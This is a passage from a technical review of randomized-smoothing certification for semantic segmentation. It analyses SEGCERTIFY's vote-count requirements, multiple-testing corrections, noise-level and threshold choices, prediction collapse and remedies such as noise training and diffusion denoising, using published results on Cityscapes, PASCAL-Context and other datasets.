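With fewer votes than this, SEGCERTIFY abstains on every pixel, even if noise never changes the network's labels. The Holm correction does not lower this minimum, because its first comparison also uses the level α/N, and the procedure stops if the pixel with the smallest p-value fails. For α = 0.001, the minimum is as follows.

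| Threshold τ | Radius R | Minimum votes, one test | Minimum votes, Cityscapes image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.67σ | 25 | 75 |
| 0.90 | 1.28σ | 66 | 204 |
| 0.95 | 1.64σ | 135 | 419 |
| 0.99 | 2.33σ | 688 | 2,136 |

Correcting for two million tests only triples the minimum number of samples, because that minimum grows with the logarithm of the number of tests, N. Raising the threshold τ from 0.75 to 0.99 increases the minimum much more, by a factor of 28, and increases the certified radius by a factor of 3.4.

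The formula explains a sudden drop in the results of Fischer and colleagues, who certified Cityscapes images with n = 300 and raised τ step by step. Certified accuracy fell slowly up to τ = 0.92 and then dropped abruptly. The highest threshold the formula allows is τ = (α/N)^(1/n), which is 0.931 for 300 votes. N is about two million because the tests were on the full-size label map, even though the network ran on images reduced to a quarter of their width and height. At τ = 0.92, a pixel can still be certified with 299 of the 300 votes. At 0.93 it needs all 300, and slightly above that no pixel can be certified. The drop therefore comes entirely from the sample count and does not show that the network becomes unstable at larger radii.

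In practice, n should be well above the minimum. Fischer and colleagues used 500 votes at τ = 0.95, and the Bonferroni correction then requires 499 of them to agree. A pixel with p = 0.99 would reach that number only 4% of the time, compared with 91% for one with p = 0.999. Most Cityscapes pixels nevertheless passed at σ = 0.25, so their labels hardly ever change under that noise.

The minimum also helps readers interpret comparisons between methods. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) compares SEGCERTIFY with a Lipschitz network, which is built so that its output can change only by a limited amount when its input changes. At a radius of 0.17 on 1024 × 1024-pixel images, SEGCERTIFY certified 39% of pixels correctly with 60 network runs per image and 85% with 120. The Lipschitz network reached 77% with a single run.

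The large jump between 60 and 120 runs comes mostly from the formula. At σ = 0.2, a radius of 0.17 requires τ = 0.80 and at least 95 runs. With 60 runs, only the two highest of the six noise levels tested, 0.4 and 0.5, can certify anything at that radius, and segmentation networks lose much of their accuracy under such strong noise. The 39% is therefore weak evidence of what smoothing can do with an adequate sample.

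Massena and colleagues also report that SEGCERTIFY took roughly 60 seconds per image, compared with 0.1 for the Lipschitz network. Going from 60 to 120 network runs added only three seconds, which suggests that most of the time went into other work, such as computing a p-value for each pixel. Fischer and colleagues spent about 30 seconds per image on p-values, using code they had not optimised. With n = 100 there are only 101 possible vote counts, so a program can avoid this delay by computing 101 p-values once and looking them up for every pixel. It would still have to run the network many times, which alone can make the method too slow for a moving vehicle.

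### Simulations with one bad component

To compare the methods under controlled conditions, Fischer and colleagues replaced the network with a simulated one that has 100 outputs (components). It mislabels each of 99 outputs with probability γ and the remaining one with probability 5γ. They increased γ from 0 to 0.1, with n₀ = n = 100, α = 0.001 and τ = 0.75.

JOINTCLASS failed almost as soon as γ rose above zero. If the components err independently, an error rate of 0.4% lowers the probability of a fully correct output to about 66%, the share a single test with 100 votes requires. INDIVCLASS worked until the test could no longer confirm a majority for the bad component. With the Bonferroni correction for 100 tests, this takes 72 of the 100 votes, so the method fails at γ of about 0.056, where that component is right 72% of the time. At that point it also stops certifying the other 99 components,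 although each is still right more than 94% of the time.

SEGCERTIFY abstains on the bad component and certifies most of the others, but its certified share also fell as γ grew. Exact binomial probabilities show that the second sample limits certification, although Fischer and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to wrong candidates from the first. At γ = 0.1, a normal component is right 90% of the time, and the chance that 100 votes pick the wrong label for it is less than one in 10²⁰. With Bonferroni, however, the component needs 93 out of 100 votes in the second sample, which it gets only 21% of the time. When Fischer and colleagues raised both samples to 1,000 votes, SEGCERTIFY certified nearly everything. The larger second sample explains that improvement, and increasing only the first sample's size, n₀, would change almost nothing.

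Another simulation kept γ at 0.05 while increasing the number of components, N. As N grew, the certified share fell and Holm's advantage over Bonferroni widened. The paper gives n = 1,000 votes and α = 0.1, but with that many votes practically every component would pass even at N = 1,000,000. The decline fits 100 votes much better. With 100 votes, Bonferroni would certify 99.6% of the components at N = 100 and 44% at N = 1,000,000, where Holm would certify about 62%. Holm can therefore help when many components are just below the cut-off, which was rare in the real images.

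### Tolerating a few false certificates

For some uses, a handful of false certificates among two million pixels would do no harm. Lehmann and Romano generalised the familywise error rate for such cases to the k-familywise error rate (k-FWER), the probability of making k or more type I errors. Testing every hypothesis at level kα/N keeps the k-FWER at or below α. They also give a stepwise version that corresponds to Holm's. Both procedures are valid however the tests on different pixels depend on each other.

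Fischer and colleagues built this option into SEGCERTIFY as an error budget. In their simulations with a million components, allowing a single error considerably increased the certified share. A budget helps only if the looser level lowers the required vote count by at least one. The single-step rule gives these figures for a Cityscapes image with τ = 0.75, n = 100 and α = 0.001.

| False certificates allowed per image | Votes needed out of 100 | Abstention probability at p = 0.95 |
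|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98 | 88% |
| 4 | 97 | 74% |
| 36 | 96 | 56% |
| 2,097 (0.1% of pixels) | 94 | 23% |
| 20,971 (1% of pixels) | 93 | 13% |

Allowing one, two or three errors changes nothing here. Even allowing errors in 1% of all pixels helps less than doubling the number of votes, which lowers the last column to 4% without allowing any errors. Allowing errors therefore makes sense mainly where extra network runs are impossible.

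Hemerik points out that, under the relaxed guarantee, the user can no longer be confident that there are no false positives. If k is 4 and the procedure rejects five hypotheses, most of the five could be wrong. Segmentation certifies far more pixels than that, but the guarantee limits only the number of false certificates, not their location. A budget of 2,097 pixels would cover a square of about 46 by 46 pixels, enough to contain a distant pedestrian. Fischer and colleagues also mention controlling the false discovery rate, which is the expected proportion of issued certificates that are false. They did not pursue it because it replaces a guarantee about each image with one about an average.

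### Certified explanations

SEGCERTIFY works with any function that assigns one of several labels to each pixel, not only segmentation networks. In *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025) applied it to attribution maps, which score how much each pixel contributed to a classifier's output. A tiny perturbation can change such a map greatly without changing the classifier's label. To turn a map into a segmentation, they labelled the K% of pixels with the highest scores *important* and the rest *not important*. Each noisy copy of the image then produces a new map, which gives every pixel one vote. A pixel is certified as important or not important, or left blank.

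They tested 12 attribution methods on five ImageNet classifiers, using 100 images of 224 × 224 pixels. With σ = 0.15, τ = 0.75, n = 100 and α = 0.001, the radius was 0.10. RISE and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) were the most robust methods when applied to the input pixels. RISE covers random parts of the image and measures how the classifier's output changes, while LRP passes the output score back through the network layer by layer. Several gradient-based methods had almost no certified pixels. However, RISE uses 6,000 random masks for each map, so 100 noisy copies take 600,000 classifier runs per image.

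A high share of certified pixels did not always mean a good explanation. When Anani and colleagues applied two of the gradient methods to the network's last layer instead of the input, nearly all pixels were certified because the maps showed almost the same grid-like pattern every time. To test whether certified pixels were in the right place, they combined four images into one and measured how many of the pixels certified as important fell within the image being explained. The two gradient methods did no better than chance. RISE and LRP did well on both the certified share and this location test. They also did well when the researchers deleted the certified pixels and tracked the drop in the classifier's confidence.

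The sample count limited these experiments too. At τ = 0.95, the certified share of every method fell to zero, and Anani and colleagues concluded that they would need more samples. An image of this size has 50,176 pixels, so the formula gives a minimum of 346 votes at τ = 0.95. With 100 votes, no threshold above 0.837 can certify anything.

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) applies the same rule to parts of a network. A circuit is a small set of a network's components that researchers identify as responsible for some behaviour, such as recognising crocodiles, and it often changes when they swap a few of the example images used to find it. The method repeats the search on random subsets of the examples, and each run votes on whether a component belongs to the circuit. If neither answer exceeds τ, the method abstains and leaves the component out. The radius here is measured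 in added, removed or replaced examples, and it is five when τ = 0.75 and each example is deleted with probability 0.95. The certified circuits had up to 80% fewer components than the uncertified ones and up to 56% higher accuracy, so in this setting the abstentions removed parts that the circuit did not need.

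## Choosing the noise level and the threshold: how the abstained share changes

SEGCERTIFY computes its radius from two settings, the noise level σ and the threshold τ. A user who needs a particular radius can turn the formula around and work out the top-class probability that each noise level requires:

p = Φ(R/σ).

An output has a certified radius above R only if its top-class probability exceeds this value. In segmentation, this value becomes the threshold τ. In classification, CERTIFY returns a label whenever it can show that one class has a majority, but a label with too small a radius is no more useful to this user than an abstention.

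| Required radius R | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.841 | 0.691 | 0.599 |
| 0.5 | 0.977 | 0.841 | 0.691 |
| 1.0 | 0.99997 | 0.977 | 0.841 |

For a radius of 0.5, a label needs 97.7% of the votes at σ = 0.25 but only 69.1% at σ = 1. More noise lowers the required vote share, but it also hides more of the image, which makes the votes less consistent and lowers the top label's actual vote share, p. The abstained share depends on whether the required vote share or p falls faster.

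### The break-even case and the ImageNet results

For a linear two-class model, the two effects cancel exactly. An input 0.6 from the model's boundary has p = Φ(0.6/σ), which is 0.992, 0.885 and 0.726 at the three noise levels. Each value is slightly above what a radius of 0.5 requires, and the certified radius is always 0.6. With enough votes, all pairs of σ and τ that give the same radius therefore work equally well for such a model. More noise helps a deep network only where its p falls more slowly than a linear model's would.

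In 2019, Cohen and colleagues trained a separate ImageNet model for each noise level and listed the best one for each radius. Standard accuracy here is the share of images that the smoothed model labels correctly, whatever their radius.

| Radius R | Best σ | Certified accuracy | Standard accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 0.5 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 1.0 | 12% | 44% |

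The third row must contain a mistake, because with 100,000 votes no certified radius can exceed about 3.8σ, which is 1.9 at σ = 0.5. The 19% figure almost certainly comes from the model with σ = 1.0, whose standard accuracy is 44%.

With that correction, the first three rows all have R = 2σ and so require the same probability, 0.977. Each time the noise level doubled, the radius doubled too, and the share of images that were classified correctly and met this requirement fell, from 49% to 37% to 19%, even though each model was trained at its own noise level. In the first row, about 18% of images had the correct label but a radius below 0.5, and a segmentation procedure with τ = 0.977 would have abstained on them.

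### Measured shares on four segmentation datasets

In 2024, Anani and colleagues ran SEGCERTIFY as a baseline on 200 images from each of four datasets. Cityscapes has 19 classes in the standard evaluation, PASCAL-Context 59 and COCO-Stuff 171. ACDC has the same classes as Cityscapes but shows streets in snow, rain, fog and darkness. All base models were trained with noise at σ = 0.25. Each table cell gives the abstained share, followed by certified accuracy in brackets.

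| σ | τ | R | Cityscapes | ACDC | PASCAL-Context | COCO-Stuff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 7% (89%) | 21% (67%) | 20% (57%) | 20% (58%) |
| 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.22 | 14% (81%) | 27% (57%) | 31% (46%) | 28% (52%) |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.34 | 26% (41%) | 26% (25%) | 41% (15%) | 45% (31%) |
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.41 | 12% (86%) | 29% (63%) | 30% (53%) | 31% (53%) |
| 0.33 | 0.95 | 0.54 | 22% (76%) | 39% (51%) | 46% (40%) | 41% (45%) |
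| 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 39% (36%) | 39% (22%) | 59% (12%) | 61% (26%) |

(The paper gives 0.52 for the radius in the fifth row, but the formula gives 0.54.)

The abstained share depends on the data as much as on the settings. At the mildest setting, the Cityscapes model abstained three times as often on ACDC as on Cityscapes, having had no training on bad weather. More classes give the votes more labels to spread over, but this cannot fully explain the differences between datasets, because the abstained share at the mildest setting is 20% on both PASCAL-Context and COCO-Stuff, although COCO-Stuff has three times as many classes.

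Abstention also affects some classes more than others. At σ = 0.25 and τ = 0.75, the abstained share on Cityscapes was 7% over all pixels but 21% when averaged over classes. The overall share is lower because roads and buildings, which cover most of a street scene, have lower abstention rates.

The abstained share also understates the damage from noise. Going from σ = 0.25 to 0.5 at τ = 0.75 raised abstentions on Cityscapes by 19 percentage points and lowered certified accuracy by 48. Most of the lost pixels therefore received a certificate for a wrong label. By subtraction, such pixels made up roughly 4% of the image at σ = 0.25 and a third of it at σ = 0.5. These figures are rough because some abstentions fall on pixels with no true label in the dataset.

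### Why two papers report different shares for the same network

In 2021, Fischer and colleagues reported abstained shares of 11%, 20% and 40% on full-size Cityscapes images at σ = 0.25, 0.33 and 0.5, higher than the 7%, 14% and 26% in the table above for the same settings. The shares differ even though Anani and colleagues used the network weights that Fischer and colleagues had published. On PASCAL-Context, the two papers' results nearly agree, and the earlier paper reported 22%, 34% and 41%.

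The choice of images is a more likely reason for the gap on Cityscapes than the correction for multiple tests. Fischer and colleagues took every fifth image of the test set, while Anani and colleagues took the first 200, and neighbouring files in Cityscapes tend to come from the same city. The papers may also differ in whether they count pixels without a true label, on which the network often abstains. The correction cannot explain the gap because Anani and colleagues report using Bonferroni's, which is slightly stricter than the Holm correction in the earlier paper and should have given them more abstentions, not fewer. A difference of 14 points between two runs of one network is larger than many improvements that papers report, so a new method needs a baseline on the same images.

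### Shrinking the image before the network labels it

Segmentation networks can work on a reduced copy of an image and then enlarge the resulting label map. Fischer and colleagues still added the noise to the full-size image and certified the full-size label map, so the radius meant the same thing at every scale. The results on Cityscapes at τ = 0.75 are below, again with certified accuracy in brackets.

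| σ | Quarter width and height | Half width and height | Full size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 7% (84%) | 6% (88%) | 11% (88%) |
| 0.33 | 9% (84%) | 8% (87%) | 20% (78%) |
| 0.50 | 13% (82%) | 10% (86%) | 40% (34%) |

At σ = 0.5, shrinking the image to a quarter of its width and height cut the abstained share from 40% to 13%. Fischer and colleagues explain that resizing removes some of the noise. Averaging each two-by-two block of pixels halves the standard deviation of independent noise, so shrinking an image to half its width and height would reduce the noise from 0.5 to about 0.25, the level used to train the network.

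Shrinking the images removes detail, which affects small objects most. At σ = 0.25, the mIoU fell from 0.59 at full size to 0.54 at half size and 0.43 at quarter size. At σ = 0.5, the lost detail hardly matters by comparison, since half-size images still reached 0.54 while full-size images dropped to 0.06. If a network has to be used at a higher noise level than it was trained on, it therefore makes sense to test a reduced scale first, since this requires no new training.

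### Raising σ or raising τ

A user who wants a larger certified radius can raise either the noise level σ or the threshold τ. For a model trained at σ = 0.25, raising the threshold works clearly better in the results of Anani and colleagues. On Cityscapes, σ = 0.25 with τ = 0.95 gives a radius of 0.41, with 12% of pixels abstained and 86% certified accuracy, while σ = 0.5 with τ = 0.75 gives a radius of 0.34, with 26% abstained and 41% certified accuracy. PASCAL-Context and COCO-Stuff show the same pattern. On ACDC, the higher noise level gives slightly less abstention (26% against 29%) but much lower certified accuracy (25% against 63%).

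The comparison is not quite fair, because the runs at τ = 0.95 used 500 votes and those at τ = 0.75 only 100. At τ = 0.75, a Cityscapes pixel needs 98 of 100 votes to pass, but would need only about 430 of 500. More votes would therefore have certified some of the 26% of pixels that were abstained, but could not have reversed the result. Even if every abstained pixel had received its correct label, certified accuracy at σ = 0.5 would have been about 67%, well below 86%.

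The higher threshold takes more computation because it requires more votes. On quarter-size images, Fischer and colleagues needed about 230 seconds per image with 500 votes and about 70 with 100. The required number of votes also limits how far a user can raise the threshold, since a radius of 0.5 at σ = 0.25 takes at least 933 votes on a Cityscapes image.

The advantage of raising τ depends on the training noise. When Fischer and colleagues shrank Cityscapes images to quarter size, which weakens the noise that reaches the network, the abstention rates were almost equal, at 11% with the higher τ (σ = 0.25, τ = 0.95) and 13% with the higher σ (σ = 0.5, τ = 0.75). On PASCAL-Context at that scale, raising τ led to slightly more abstentions than raising σ (30% against 27%), but it still gave a larger radius and higher certified accuracy (29% against 23%).

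Their experiments on point clouds test this more directly, with models trained at both noise levels. Each input consists of 2,048 points on the surface of an object such as a chair, and the network assigns every point to a part, such as a leg or the seat. Each object is scaled so that its farthest point is at distance 1 from the centre. In the next table, each model is tested at the noise level it was trained on.

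| τ | Radius at σ = 0.25 | Abstained (certified accuracy) | Radius at σ = 0.5 | Abstained (certified accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.17 | 32% (62%) | 0.34 | 44% (47%) |
| 0.85 | 0.26 | 44% (52%) | 0.52 | 54% (41%) |
| 0.95 | 0.41 | 56% (41%) | 0.82 | 67% (30%) |
| 0.99 | 0.58 | 78% (20%) | 1.16 | 87% (11%) |

Here the higher noise level gives a larger radius and fewer abstentions. At σ = 0.5 and τ = 0.85, the radius is 0.52 and the procedure abstains on 54% of points. At σ = 0.25 and τ = 0.95, the radius is 0.41 and it abstains on 56%. Certified accuracy is 41% in both cases. Models that also receive the direction of the surface at each point abstain less, on 30% of points at the larger radius and 35% at the smaller one.

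Raising τ from 0.75 to 0.95 at σ = 0.25 also added far more abstentions on point clouds (24 percentage points) than on the street scenes of Cityscapes (5). Fischer and colleagues explain that noise can move a point onto a different part of the object, which changes its correct label. In images, the noise changes a pixel's colour but not its position. Many points therefore have an intermediate p, and each increase in τ makes the model abstain on more of them.

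Training at a higher noise level than the one used for certification can also reduce abstention. When certifying at σ = 0.25 and τ = 0.75, the model trained at σ = 0.5 abstained on 23% of points, compared with 32% for the model trained at σ = 0.25. But its certified accuracy was lower, at 57% compared with 62%, because the extra training noise made its predicted labels steadier and also more often wrong.

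Training and certification should also add noise to the same input values. In *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, the language models had trained with noise only on the network traffic features that an attacker controls directly, 14 of them in one dataset. When standard smoothing then added noise to every feature, the abstained share reached the 68% mentioned earlier. The paper attributes most of the resulting loss to this mismatch. A baseline trained with noise on all features came within 4 to 19 percentage points of the paper's own method on that dataset.

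This suggests fixing the required radius first, then comparing a few pairs of σ and τ that produce it, each with a model trained at or near that σ. If retraining is impossible, the training noise level is the natural starting value for σ, and raising τ is a safer way to enlarge the radius than raising σ.

### Choosing σ separately for each input

Some inputs tolerate more noise than others, but running CERTIFY at several noise levels and keeping the largest radius is not valid, even if the user divides α among the attempts. Each noise level defines a different smoothed model, and a certificate at σ = 0.5 covers only the model that uses σ = 0.5 for every nearby input. An attacker might change the image just enough for the system to switch to σ = 0.25, where the majority label may be different.

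*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) proves that a certificate remains sound when the noise level is chosen for each input, if the choice stays constant throughout the certified region. If the votes support a radius of 0.8 but the noise level is only guaranteed to stay the same within a distance of 0.3, the certified radius is the smaller value, 0.3. The choice of noise level therefore needs its own certificate, and if that certificate can fail with probability β, the total failure probability becomes α + β.

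Choosing the setting without using the image avoids the problem. For example, a vehicle could use its clock to choose between a day setting and a night setting, since an attacker cannot affect the clock by changing pixels.

### When more noise leads to fewer abstentions

So far, abstentions have mostly risen with the noise level. On ACDC, however, raising σ from 0.33 to 0.5 at τ = 0.75 lowered the abstained share from 27% to 26%, and its class average from 47% to 33%. Certified accuracy also dropped, from 57% to 25%.

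Niazi and colleagues studied this effect over a much wider range of noise levels. They used τ = 0.75 and the face-segmentation network mentioned earlier, which was not trained on noisy images. The last column shows the remaining pixels, which were certified with a wrong label.

| σ | Abstained | Certified accuracy | mIoU | Certified but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6% | 90% | 0.61 | 4% |
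| 0.2 | 11% | 84% | 0.45 | 5% |
| 0.3 | 24% | 69% | 0.30 | 7% |
| 0.4 | 43% | 42% | 0.14 | 16% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 27% | 0.05 | 33% |
| 0.6 | 25% | 26% | 0.03 | 49% |
| 0.8 | 9% | 28% | 0.02 | 63% |
| 1.0 | 9% | 27% | 0.02 | 64% |

The abstained share peaks at 43% and then falls to 9%, although the segmentation is worthless by then. Niazi and colleagues call this a prediction collapse. Under heavy noise, the network gives nearly every pixel the same label, whatever the image shows. The votes then agree almost perfectly, so the test certifies the labels. The mIoU fits this explanation. If one label covers the whole image and is right for 27% of the pixels, its intersection over union is about 0.27 and every other class scores zero. The average over a dozen or so classes is then about 0.02.

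Choosing a noise level requires checking certified accuracy and mIoU as well as the radius and the abstained share. σ = 1.0 has a larger radius than σ = 0.2 (0.67 against 0.13) and a smaller abstained share (9% against 11%), but its certified accuracy and mIoU are lower. The mIoU reveals the problem at lower noise levels than certified accuracy does. At σ = 0.3, certified accuracy was still 69%, but the mIoU had fallen by more than half from 0.74 at σ = 0.01.

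The same paper has an even clearer case in classification. A network that decides whether a person is smiling had a certified accuracy of 93% at σ = 0.02. At every noise level from 0.2 to 2.0, it labelled every face as not smiling, so it abstained on no images and its certified accuracy was 45%, the share of test images in which the person was not smiling. The average radius was 1.5σ, the largest that 100 votes can support, so practically every noisy copy of every image received the same vote. The certificates were true, since no small change to an image could alter its label, but the label no longer depended on whether the person was smiling.

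This failure was already visible in 2023, when Laousy, Araujo and colleagues extended the measurements of Fischer and colleagues to σ = 1 in *Towards Better Certified Segmentation via Diffusion Models*, using the network trained at σ = 0.25. From σ = 0.5 to σ = 1, the abstained share fell from 40% to 31% on Cityscapes and from 41% to 13% on PASCAL-Context, while certified accuracy fell to 6% and 8%, respectively. Laousy and colleagues noted that the network appeared to give many pixels the wrong class.

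On full-size Cityscapes images at σ = 0.25, a network trained only on clean images abstained on 8% of pixels, compared with 11% for the noise-trained network, but its certified accuracy was 18%, compared with 88%. At σ = 1, it abstained on 98% of pixels. Under unfamiliar noise, a network can therefore predict one label consistently or vary among many, so the abstained share alone cannot distinguish a collapsed model from a good one.

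An easy way to test for collapse is to count how often the smoothed model returns each label. If one label becomes dominant as σ rises, or if certified accuracy levels off near that label's share of the data, the noise level is too high for the model.

### What high dimension does and does not rule out

Some theoretical results suggest that smoothing must fail on large images, and Laousy and colleagues cite a series of them from 2020 onwards. The best known concern changes bounded in the ℓ∞ norm, where every input value may change by up to ε at once. Changing all *d* values by ε produces a Euclidean norm of ε√d, so a certificate with Euclidean radius R covers such a change only up to ε = R/√d, which shrinks as the image grows. The results show that replacing the Gaussian with any of a broad range of other noise distributions does not fundamentally improve this.

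A Cityscapes street scene has about 6.3 million colour values, so a radius of 0.41 covers a uniform change of only about 0.04 of a brightness step, on a scale of 255 steps. A change of one full step everywhere has a norm of 9.8. Covering it at τ = 0.95 would take a noise level of about 6, while pixel values range only from 0 to 1. The certificates in this section are therefore meaningful for changes concentrated in a small part of the image, but give almost no guarantee against a faint change to all of it.

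These results do not rule out Euclidean guarantees. The radius formula does not contain the number of input values, and Cohen and colleagues argue that larger images can tolerate more noise. If an image has four times the width and height, averaging each four-by-four block of pixels reduces the noise level to a quarter. A model that uses the extra pixels well can therefore handle four times the noise level and certify four times the radius. However, the same visible pattern also has four times the norm on the larger image, so the larger radius only covers visible changes of the same strength as before. A fixed radius such as 0.41 therefore covers only weaker changes on a Cityscapes image than it does on a thumbnail.

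For every method, the certified regions under the Euclidean norm cannot overlap if two images should receive different labels, so at least one of the radii can be no more than half the distance between the images. For example, a distant pedestrian might cover 10 by 20 pixels and differ from the background by 0.1 in each colour value. The images with and without the pedestrian are then 2.4 apart, so each can have a radius of up to 1.2, which is larger than the highest radius in the street-scene measurements above, 0.82. This limit therefore does not force an abstention on the pedestrian, and a better base model could in principle certify those pixels.

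## Finding the cause of abstentions and strengthening the model under noise

When a certified image has a fifth of its pixels blank, the cause may be too few votes, a network that noise confuses, or labels that overlap too much to tell apart. More votes only help in the first case, so it makes sense to find the cause before adding votes or retraining the network.

### A diagnostic procedure

1. Choose a few dozen inputs with many abstentions and rerun them with ten times as many votes in both samples. Keep the counts for all labels.
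2. Separate the abstentions that disappear from those that remain.
3. For those that remain, mark where they lie in the image and list the labels that share the votes.
4. Run the base model on clean images and on noisy copies, and compare its ordinary accuracy on the two.

Rerunning certification with more votes removes only type II errors. Abstentions that disappear in the rerun therefore came from sampling, and most of those that remain come from the model.

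The rerun still leaves some pixels undecided. On a Cityscapes image with τ = 0.75, α = 0.001 and the Bonferroni correction, a pixel needs 98% of 100 votes, about 83% of 1,000 votes or about 78% of 10,000 to pass. With 1,000 votes, nearly every pixel with p above 0.86 passes. If a pixel gets less than about 71%, its p is almost certainly below 0.75, because the standard error of its vote share is 1.4 percentage points. Pixels between 71% and 83% stay undecided without more votes.

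The rerun serves only as a diagnosis, unless the user reserved part of α for it in advance.

The fourth step shows how much the noise itself lowers accuracy. For example, Anani and colleagues trained a COCO-Stuff network that labelled 63% of pixels correctly on clean images and 53% on noisy ones at σ = 0.25. A much larger gap would suggest that the network has not learned to label noisy images.

| Finding | First remedy to try |
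|---|---|
| Abstentions disappear with more votes | A larger sample count |
| Accuracy collapses on noisy images | Noise training or denoising |
| Abstentions cluster in one kind of scene | Training images of such scenes |
| Near-synonyms share the votes | Merging the labels, which changes what the certificate covers |

### Boundaries explain less than the pictures suggest

In certified street scenes, the abstained pixels seem to trace object outlines. Anani and colleagues checked this by marking a band around every border in the true label map, with a margin setting of 10 pixels. They measured the share of pixels on which SEGCERTIFY abstained inside and outside the band, using 100 images from each dataset at σ = 0.25 and τ = 0.75. The last two rows below are calculated from their numbers.

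| | Cityscapes | ACDC | PASCAL-Context | COCO-Stuff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstained, all pixels | 7.3% | 21.8% | 20.6% | 21.7% |
| Abstained, boundary pixels | 19.3% | 35.0% | 26.8% | 26.4% |
| Abstained, other pixels | 5.1% | 20.2% | 20.0% | 20.5% |
| Boundary pixels as a share of the image | 15% | 11% | 9% | 20% |
| Share of abstentions at boundaries | 41% | 17% | 11% | 25% |

If b is the share of Cityscapes pixels that lie on boundaries, then 19.3b + 5.1(1 − b) = 7.3, so b = 0.155. Boundary pixels therefore account for 0.155 × 19.3 = 3.0 of the 7.3 percentage points, or about two fifths of the abstentions. On ACDC they account for less than a fifth. These results are approximate because the published averages are rounded.

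If the network abstained on boundary pixels only as often as on other pixels, the abstained share would fall from 7.3% to 5.1% on Cityscapes, but only from 21.8% to 20.2% on ACDC. The network abstains more often away from boundaries on ACDC than on boundaries in Cityscapes. Since it was trained only on Cityscapes, the cause of the abstentions on ACDC is more likely to be snow, fog and darkness than the difficulty of drawing outlines.

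Boundary pixels are also more likely to be certified with a wrong label. On Cityscapes, SEGCERTIFY certified 71% of boundary pixels correctly and roughly 10% with a wrong label. It certified a wrong label for only about 3% of the other pixels.

### Which labels compete

Anani and colleagues also recorded which labels the network alternated between on abstained pixels in 40 images per dataset. The most frequent sets included *clouds* and *sky-other* in COCO-Stuff, *floor* and *ground* in PASCAL-Context, and *building* and *vegetation* in Cityscapes. Larger sets also recurred, such as *grass*, *mountain* and *sky* in PASCAL-Context, and *dirt*, *grass*, *gravel*, *ground-other* and *sand* in COCO-Stuff.

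Their view that competing labels are often close in meaning fits *floor* and *ground*, which human annotators might also confuse, and training with noise will not separate labels whose definitions overlap. It fits other sets less well. *Building* and *person* are also a frequent pair in Cityscapes, but they have little in common except that a vehicle must avoid both. People often stand in front of buildings, so this pair probably reflects borders and small figures that noise blends into the background. *Grass*, *mountain* and *sky* share only a category as broad as *nature*, which suggests that the network is no longer recognizing what is in the image.

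### Training on noisy images

The standard remedy is to add Gaussian noise to the training images, usually at the σ planned for certification. The network then learns features that remain detectable under noise, so its votes agree more often, which raises p. The guarantee still holds because the radius theorem applies to any base model.

Training a network on noisy images can greatly increase its certified accuracy. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* reports that, at σ = 0.5, sampling certified the correct label for 8.4% of CIFAR-10 images with a network trained on clean images and 63.4% with one trained on noisy images. On ImageNet, the share rose from 0.4% to 56.5%. In segmentation, Laousy and colleagues tested both kinds of network on PASCAL-Context at σ = 0.25. The network trained on clean images abstained on 52% of pixels and had a certified accuracy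 of 31%, while the noise-trained network abstained on 22% and had a certified accuracy of 55%.

The noise-trained network does worse on clean images. On PASCAL-Context, its accuracy without noise was 53%, compared with 77% for the ordinary network, and its mIoU was 0.18, compared with 0.42. On Cityscapes, the loss in accuracy was only six points. Lower accuracy on clean images matters most if another part of the system also uses the network without smoothing.

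More elaborate training can raise p further. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) lists published CIFAR-10 results for several such methods. At a radius of 0.5, plain noise training certified 43% of images correctly, compared with 63% for SmoothAdv, which trains on attacks against the smoothed model, and 59% for MACER, which directly maximises the certified radius. SmoothAdv and MACER take more computation to train but no more to certify an input.

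Another option is to average the outputs of several noise-trained networks for each vote, which evens out their individual errors. In the ImageNet comparison above, such an ensemble certified 61.2% of images instead of 56.5%. Each vote then requires running every network in the ensemble.

### Removing the noise before labelling

Denoising cleans each noisy copy of the image before the segmentation network labels it, and leaves the network unchanged. Laousy and colleagues used a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove Gaussian noise in many small steps. Their program adds the usual noise, finds the diffusion step that matches this noise level, and estimates the clean image from there in a single step. The denoiser and the network together form a new base model, so the radius formula still applies.

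The table gives their abstained shares at τ = 0.75, with certified accuracy in brackets. HRNet is the noise-trained network measured earlier. The transformer is a newer, stronger network trained only on clean images.

| Dataset | σ | HRNet, no denoising | HRNet, denoising | Transformer, denoising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 0.25 | 11% (88%) | 26% (70%) | 24% (77%) |
| Cityscapes | 0.5 | 40% (34%) | 41% (55%) | 36% (65%) |
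| Cityscapes | 1.0 | 31% (6%) | 60% (36%) | 53% (47%) |
| PASCAL-Context | 0.25 | 22% (55%) | 27% (47%) | 28% (67%) |
| PASCAL-Context | 0.5 | 41% (17%) | 46% (42%) | 40% (54%) |
| PASCAL-Context | 1.0 | 13% (8%) | 77% (15%) | 62% (28%) |

With the same HRNet, denoising never lowered the abstained share. At σ = 0.5 on Cityscapes, the share hardly moved, yet certified accuracy rose by 21 percentage points because far fewer pixels received a certificate for a wrong label. By subtraction, such pixels fell from about a quarter of the image to a few per cent. (The subtraction is again rough, probably because of pixels that have no true label.)

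At σ = 0.25, denoising made HRNet worse on Cityscapes. Laousy and colleagues suggest two reasons: HRNet had trained on that noise level, and the diffusion model accepts only 256 × 256 images, which means shrinking each street scene and enlarging it again. Results from an HRNet trained on clean images support the second reason. At σ = 0.25, that model abstained on 42% of pixels when it labelled the enlarged images at full size, but on only 22% when it labelled them at a quarter of the width and height.

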